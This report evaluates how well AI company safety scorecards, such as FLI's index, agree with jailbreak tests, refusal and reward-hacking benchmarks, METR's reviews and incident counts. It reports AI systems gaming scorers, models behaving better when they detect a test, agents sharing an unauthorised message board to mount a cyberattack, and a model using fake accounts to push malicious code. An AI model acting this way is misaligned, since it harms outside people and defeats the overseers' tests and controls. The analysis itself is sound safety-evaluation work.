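The domain grades rank the companies in much the same order. Across nine companies, with ties given average ranks, the 15 correlations between pairs of domains range from 0.64 to 0.98 and average 0.85.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
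| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The highest correlation is between safety frameworks and information sharing. Those two domains concern published commitments and openness, so they ought to be related. The correlation of 0.87 between existential safety and governance is more surprising, since governance covers matters such as company structure and whistleblowing. Well-run companies may do well in most domains. The reviewers' general impressions of each company could also have affected all its grades, as with the halo effect in ESG ratings. FLI assigned reviewers to particular domains, which should have limited this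 effect, but nobody can measure it without the reviewers' individual grades.

The indicators in a good scorecard need not correlate highly. da Silva Vieira and colleagues distinguish reflective from formative indicators. Reflective indicators share a single underlying cause, so they should agree. Formative indicators jointly define what is being measured and may be unrelated, as income and clean air are in an index of wellbeing. FLI's domains look formative, because a company needs both a good whistleblowing policy and protection against misuse, and neither causes the other. If so, their strong agreement needs an explanation, such as company size, a common safety culture or a shared reliance on disclosure.

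Current harms agrees least with the other domains. Its correlations with the other five average 0.77, while those five correlate with one another at 0.90 on average. Without the top three companies, its correlation is 0.06 with safety frameworks and −0.35 with risk assessment. The remaining six companies are too few to establish a negative relationship, but we see no sign in these grades that the lower-ranked companies with better documents also have better results.

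### Model capability

An index of safety practices would lack discriminant validity if it only ranked companies by how capable their models are. FLI used a capability leaderboard to choose the nine companies but doesn't list their positions beside its grades. It mentions that DeepSeek, which came eighth for safety, had no model in the top ten at the time, but a single company is very weak evidence that the grades follow capability.

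Most people in the field would expect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to also have the three most capable sets of models. If they did, a capability ranking would correlate with FLI's at 0.68 on average, even if the other six companies were in random order. The actual correlation could be higher or lower, and FLI could easily calculate it from the leaderboard it used.

The other scorecards show that the two orders can differ. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the first three places for transparency, with 95, 72 and 66 points, but none of them was among the companies FLI selected for capability. In SaferAI's study, the Emirati company G42 came third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. But Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so G42's score may reflect real merit or the benefit of taking advice from its grader.

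A correlation with capability wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because companies with stronger models have more reason to test for dangerous abilities and more money to do it. But it would matter to a reader who took the index as a ranking of danger, because a company with weak safeguards and a weak model may pose less risk than one with good safeguards and a very powerful model. FLI grades companies' practices and doesn't account for this.

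### Different weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind remain the top three companies whatever weights we use to average the six domains. In every domain, Google DeepMind's letter grade is higher than those of the other six companies, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades are never lower than Google DeepMind's.

The weights matter more lower in the ranking. Judging by the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta for fourth place if the weight on current harms rose from 17 per cent to more than about 39 per cent, with the rest divided equally. Leaving current harms out would put xAI fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

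The letter grades don't quite reproduce the published order, even with FLI's own weights. Converted back to points, Alibaba Cloud's six grades average 0.68 and Z.ai's average 0.57, but Z.ai finished ahead by 0.88 to 0.87. FLI generally rounds down, so an F can stand for anything from 0 to 0.69 points. Z.ai has three Fs to Alibaba Cloud's two, and the points it lost in rounding were enough to reverse the order. Which of the two came fifth therefore matters little.

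In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) measure how far a component's influence on the total departs from its weight. Extending earlier work by Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli, they estimate how much the variance of the total would fall on average if one component were held fixed. Nine companies are too few for the curves they fit, but with a straight line their measure reduces to the squared correlation between a component and the total. The table shows this squared correlation for each domain in FLI's letter grades. It also shows each domain's share of the variance in the total, calculated with the covariance formula that Berg and colleagues used for ESG ratings.

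| Domain | Weight | Squared correlation with total | Share of the total's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 16.7% | 0.98 | 18.5% |
| Governance | 16.7% | 0.94 | 19.8% |
| Safety frameworks | 16.7% | 0.92 | 17.5% |
| Existential safety | 16.7% | 0.90 | 10.7% |
| Risk assessment | 16.7% | 0.89 | 18.9% |
| Current harms | 16.7% | 0.67 | 14.6% |

Existential safety contributes only about half as much variance to the total as governance does, because six of the nine companies got an F for it, but its squared correlation with the total is high. Becker and colleagues separate a component's own influence from the influence that comes from its correlation with other components. They note that if nearly all of the influence comes from correlation, changing the component's weight may have little effect. This appears to be true of existential safety. Doubling its weight would reflect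 FLI's priorities better but leave the letter-based order unchanged.

Ranking companies on information sharing alone gives almost the same order as the whole index. Removing that domain leaves the order based on letter grades unchanged, so it isn't the only source of open companies' advantage.

Changing the formula would have a larger effect than changing the weights. With a geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero. If every F counted as zero, the six companies with an F for existential safety would tie for last place. FLI's average lets them make up for that F with better grades in other areas, which is questionable given FLI's emphasis on existential risk.

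First place is less secure in SaferAI's ratings than in FLI's. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34 to 33 because it scores much better on governance, 49 to 35. If the weight on governance fell from a quarter to below about 19 per cent, with the other three parts weighted equally, OpenAI would come first. Using a geometric mean of the four parts would also put OpenAI first, by 33.0 to 32.4. In AI Lab Watch's scores, Anthropic leads by six points, and weighting the seven categories equally would not change the order of the top three.

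### High rank and low marks

None of the scorecards gives high marks to the leading company, Anthropic, which has a C+ from FLI, 34 per cent from SaferAI and 27 per cent from AI Lab Watch. SaferAI's figure for Meta is four times AI Lab Watch's, though both put Meta behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The percentages aren't on a common scale, and Stelling and colleagues chose a standard drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Even a company that combined the best current practice on every criterion would score only 51 per cent by that standard.

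A company can therefore rank first and still be unsafe, and some of the people behind FLI's index evidently think this is true of Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published an open letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories include Max Tegmark, FLI's chair; Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president and chief executive; David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers who had graded Anthropic that summer; and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was on the Winter 2025 panel.

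The signatories' criticism is consistent with the index. Its reviewers gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety and criticised it for retreating from its commitment to pause, a charge the statement also makes. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning about its dangers, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. FLI has an indicator for policy work but none specifically for racing to build self-improving AI. A company could therefore score well on the index while doing what the statement most strongly condemns.

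The statement provides little evidence about the ranking because it doesn't rate the other companies. Its first sentence says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race and criticises Anthropic for trading on a reputation for safety, but someone could sign it and still believe that every other developer is worse.

The breadth of the coalition is less persuasive than it looks. The signatories include both safety campaigners and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Agreement between raters with opposed interests is usually good evidence, but only if one side is inclined to favour the company. Here both sides had reasons to object to Anthropic, the campaigners because it is building powerful AI and the accelerationists because it has supported regulation. Some signatories also have ties to competitors, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Nolan (2026), in *Inside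 Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic losing allies who helped to make it, which is harder to explain by rivalry.

Earlier in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Anthropic endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, but only if other well-resourced developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. On this view, a developer that stops alone leaves the lead to others. FLI objects that Anthropic and the other companies making such offers don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide, and that none has committed to move first.

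## Model tests, non-public evidence and incidents as checks on the scorecards

Attacks on the models, an outside evaluator's review of a company's internal records, and accidents that happened after the grading can reveal errors that all the scorecards took from the companies' own documents. Comparing the scorecards with each other can't reveal these errors, because every scorecard contains them.

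### Attacks on models' safeguards

FAR.AI, an AI research non-profit in Berkeley, tested how easily an attacker could get help with weapons or cyberattacks from four developers' leading models. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biological weapons. They tried 1,000 jailbreaks that software assembled at random and 500 that experts assembled. The results date from the week of 13 July 2026.

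| Developer | Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

FLI ranks these four developers in the order of the table. Anthropic and OpenAI tie in FAR.AI's results, so ρ is 0.95, but with only four companies the exact p-value is 0.17. The match is still more informative than a match with another scorecard would be, because it is the kind of agreement between different methods that Campbell and Fiske wanted. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its reviewers couldn't have used these results, and a well-written safety report doesn't help a model resist an attack.

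FAR.AI's order also seems reliable, since it stayed the same under other ways of estimating the cost. For Gemini and Grok, the success rates of the random and expert jailbreaks correlated at 0.93 across ten combinations of model and domain. But both sets used the same components, and Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they describe as powerful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore warns that a model with no universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

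Results like these also go out of date. In July, F5 Labs (2026), part of a security vendor, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25. In August it put Anthropic's models in the top four places and Grok 4.5 last, much as FAR.AI's results would suggest, but it now listed Grok 4.3 at 70.28. Either xAI had improved the model's safeguards or F5 Labs had changed its test. Anyone validating a scorecard against this leaderboard would have got a different picture of xAI in July than in August.

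### Agents that cheat

On 1 December 2026, the company Gray Swan launched a broader set of tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) games the scoring system or oversteps its limits instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using.

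| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
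| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

If developers are ranked by their best models, OpenAI comes first, followed by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the correlation with FLI's ranking is ρ = 0.80 (p = 0.33). If Google DeepMind is ranked by Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, it drops to last place and ρ falls to 0.60. Google DeepMind's best and worst models are 55 percentage points apart, a larger gap than the one between its best model and xAI's.

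These tests grade individual models, so comparing them with FLI's company grades requires deciding whether to score a company by its flagship model, its worst model or an average weighted by how many people use each one. All of these options are defensible, and they can produce different rankings. The tests also don't cover whistleblowing policies or plans for controlling very advanced AI, which are a large part of what FLI's reviewers assess.

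Small differences between models in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's rate, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Repetition measures a model's behaviour in those scenarios more precisely, but it doesn't add scenarios, much as adding experts doesn't add companies.

The order also depends on the kind of safety tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another, so an overall ranking would again depend on how the benchmarks are weighted.

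### Refusals, and who makes the tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a composite index on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. The index combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, and it gives refusals more weight (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Suppose model A refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85 per cent and answers 95 per cent. Model A ranks higher only if refusals have more than 71 per cent of the weight.

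The index tests closed models through the developers' own services, including any filters those services apply. It tests openly released models without separate safety filters, because anyone who downloads such a model can leave the filters off. Testing without filters fairly represents what a determined attacker could do, but is less fair as a measure of what ordinary customers get, and it puts DeepSeek and Mistral at a disadvantage. The index also leaves out manipulation, bias and privacy, where the right response is often debatable. A match between its ranking and FLI's would confirm something about how well companies' models refuse clearly harmful requests, but very little about how the companies are run.

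Agreement between the new model tests would be only partly independent evidence. Artificial Analysis published its index with a list of risks that it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, and Gray Swan was among the supporters. The list covers cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Gray Swan's tracker divides its "general risks" into nearly the same five areas.

Some test makers also do business with developers. According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is also working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them.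 The same reasoning applies to public leaderboards, although they are a different arrangement.

Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, which makes favouritism riskier, as disclosure seemed to do for ESG raters. But outsiders can't rerun the tests, because Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that models don't learn the answers in training.

### Models that suspect a test

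A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it works out it is being tested. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI reports in *AI safety* that OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

This can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks but in only 1 per cent when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 90 per cent of tests. Its measured rate is

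0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

Model B misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks, whether or not it identifies a task as a possible test. Model A misbehaves less than half as often as B in the test, but twice as often in use.

Testers can't yet say how much of a model's good behaviour comes from recognising that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, both found an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, the most aggressive of those they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises a related worry that a company's training may merely have taught its models to do well on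 alignment benchmarks, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Test awareness probably matters less for FAR.AI's results than for Gray Swan's. A real attacker sends much the same prompts as a tester, so a model that refuses because a prompt looks like a test will also refuse the attacker. A test for reward hacking is meant to show how an agent behaves when nobody seems to be watching, which it can't do if the agent recognises the test.

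### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has seen some of what companies don't publish. In August 2026 Anthropic released a risk report that concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the report's internal version.

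Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

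FLI's reviewers finished reading FLI's evidence before this report existed, but they were in the same position as the report's public readers. A panel that saw only the public version would probably overrate the monitoring. A larger panel would make the same error, and only someone with other evidence could have noticed it.

The finding is limited to one safeguard at one company, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they had only the report to work from. METR later got much wider access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An earlier review, METR's *Review of "Risks from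 automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Both times, METR accepted Anthropic's overall verdict but doubted parts of the case for it, and a letter grade can't show both judgments.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers to move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers mostly have to take METR's word for what it saw, so non-public evidence reaches them as another expert opinion, though a better-informed one.

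That makes METR's independence important. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too little, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR doesn't take payment for its assessments, but it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for one investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR has published several conclusions unwelcome to the company, but these ties could still make METR's assessments gentler than an outsider's.

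This evidence can't yet check a ranking, because METR has had internal access to only some of the companies. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR pilot study, lists the participants as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which are also the top four companies in FLI's Summer 2026 index. If FLI lowered Anthropic's grade because of what METR found, it would penalise a company for letting an evaluator in, while any weaknesses at the five lower companies would not affect their grades because nobody had looked for them.

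### Agents that left their test environments

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI then revealed that its own models, which it had been running as agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had shared an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

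GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, working with a more capable unreleased model, according to Epoch AI. The attack grew out of tests that began on 7 July. FAR.AI's results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak, date from the following week. These findings are compatible because FAR.AI tested whether outsiders could talk the model into causing harm, while the incident showed what it would do in pursuit of its own task. But a reader who took the leaderboard as a general measure of safety would have been badly misled.

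On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an evaluation partner's mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three cases by searching 141,000 transcripts. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, and came across it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

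A separate incident happened in AISI's own tests of Claude Mythos 5, where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

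Responsibility is hard to assign in these cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic was running its models without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such evaluations. Anyone counting incidents by company has to decide whether a partner's misconfiguration or a government's test counts against the developer.

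### Why raw counts mislead

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the first two places in FLI's ranking. If no other company in the index had had an incident like these, and incidents were unrelated to rank, the chance of both falling on the top two of nine would be 1 in 36. The pattern is more likely to arise because these two companies have unusually capable models, test them heavily on hacking, search the records and publish what they find, than because high safety grades predict hacking.

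The number of incidents the public hears about is roughly

reported incidents = agent runs × true incident rate × share found and disclosed.

Take two invented developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 100 million | 20 million |
| True incidents per 10 million runs | 1 | 3 |
| True incidents | 10 | 6 |
| Share found and disclosed | 80% | 33% |
| Reported incidents | 8 | 2 |
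| Reported incidents per 10 million runs | 0.8 | 1.0 |

By raw count, A looks four times as dangerous as B. Dividing the counts by usage makes B look slightly worse than A, but B's agents actually cause incidents three times as often. The remaining error comes from differences in what the developers disclose, which published usage figures can't correct. A developer that never searched its records would report no incidents and so appear perfectly safe.

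Anthropic's figures illustrate the problem. Its first search found only three incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. If Anthropic had not been preparing files for METR, the public count might still be three.

### What a test of prediction would need

*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses how to anticipate future incidents. A scorecard that could anticipate them would have predictive validity, meaning agreement with a criterion collected later, and would no longer depend on anyone's opinion of the companies.

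A researcher would fix the scores first and then count only incidents that happened afterwards, dating each by when it happened rather than when it was disclosed. FLI's Summer 2026 scores could be tested against the Hugging Face attack, which happened in July, but not against Anthropic's fourth incident. That happened in January, though nobody knew about it when the reviewers graded. For later editions, the researcher should also recalculate the score without the safety-incident indicator that FLI now has. Otherwise, if a company has incidents regularly, an index that counts last year's will partly predict this year's even if its other 36 indicators contribute nothing.

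People who don't know the companies' scores should decide what counts as an incident, how serious it was and whose fault it was. They also need records that are comparable across companies. Mählmann could test credit ratings against defaults because creditors notice a missed payment even if the borrower doesn't announce it. But an agent could leave its test environment without anyone outside the company noticing. To get comparable records, the same outside evaluator would have to search every company's transcripts in the same way, or a law would have to require companies to search and report. In either case, each company would have to reveal how many runs the search covered.

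Serious incidents are also rare, which makes it hard to compare developers' incident rates. Suppose two developers run the same number of agents and one has twice the other's incident rate. That developer will have two-thirds of the incidents on average. A study would need about 70 incidents in total to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. Counting lesser failures, such as an agent using a password without permission, would produce a large enough sample sooner, provided that developers with more lesser failures also have more serious ones.

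A controlled test avoids the problems of usage and disclosure because the number of runs is known. AISI's result of nine in 43 is a rate of 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 11 to 35. But if another developer's model had misbehaved in three of 43 runs, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12 in an exact test). To compare models reliably, each would need a few hundred runs, preferably across many different tasks. The models might also recognise the test.

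Finally, the scorecard would have to predict incidents better than a simpler measure does. More capable models can break out of environments that hold weaker ones, and companies with more users have more opportunities for accidents. If a ranking by model capability predicted incidents as well as FLI's grades did, the grades would have added nothing. With nine companies, it would be very hard to separate the effects of capability from those of the practices FLI grades. Comparing successive models from the same company would provide more cases and hold some company characteristics constant, but FLI would have to grade the company's practices at each release.
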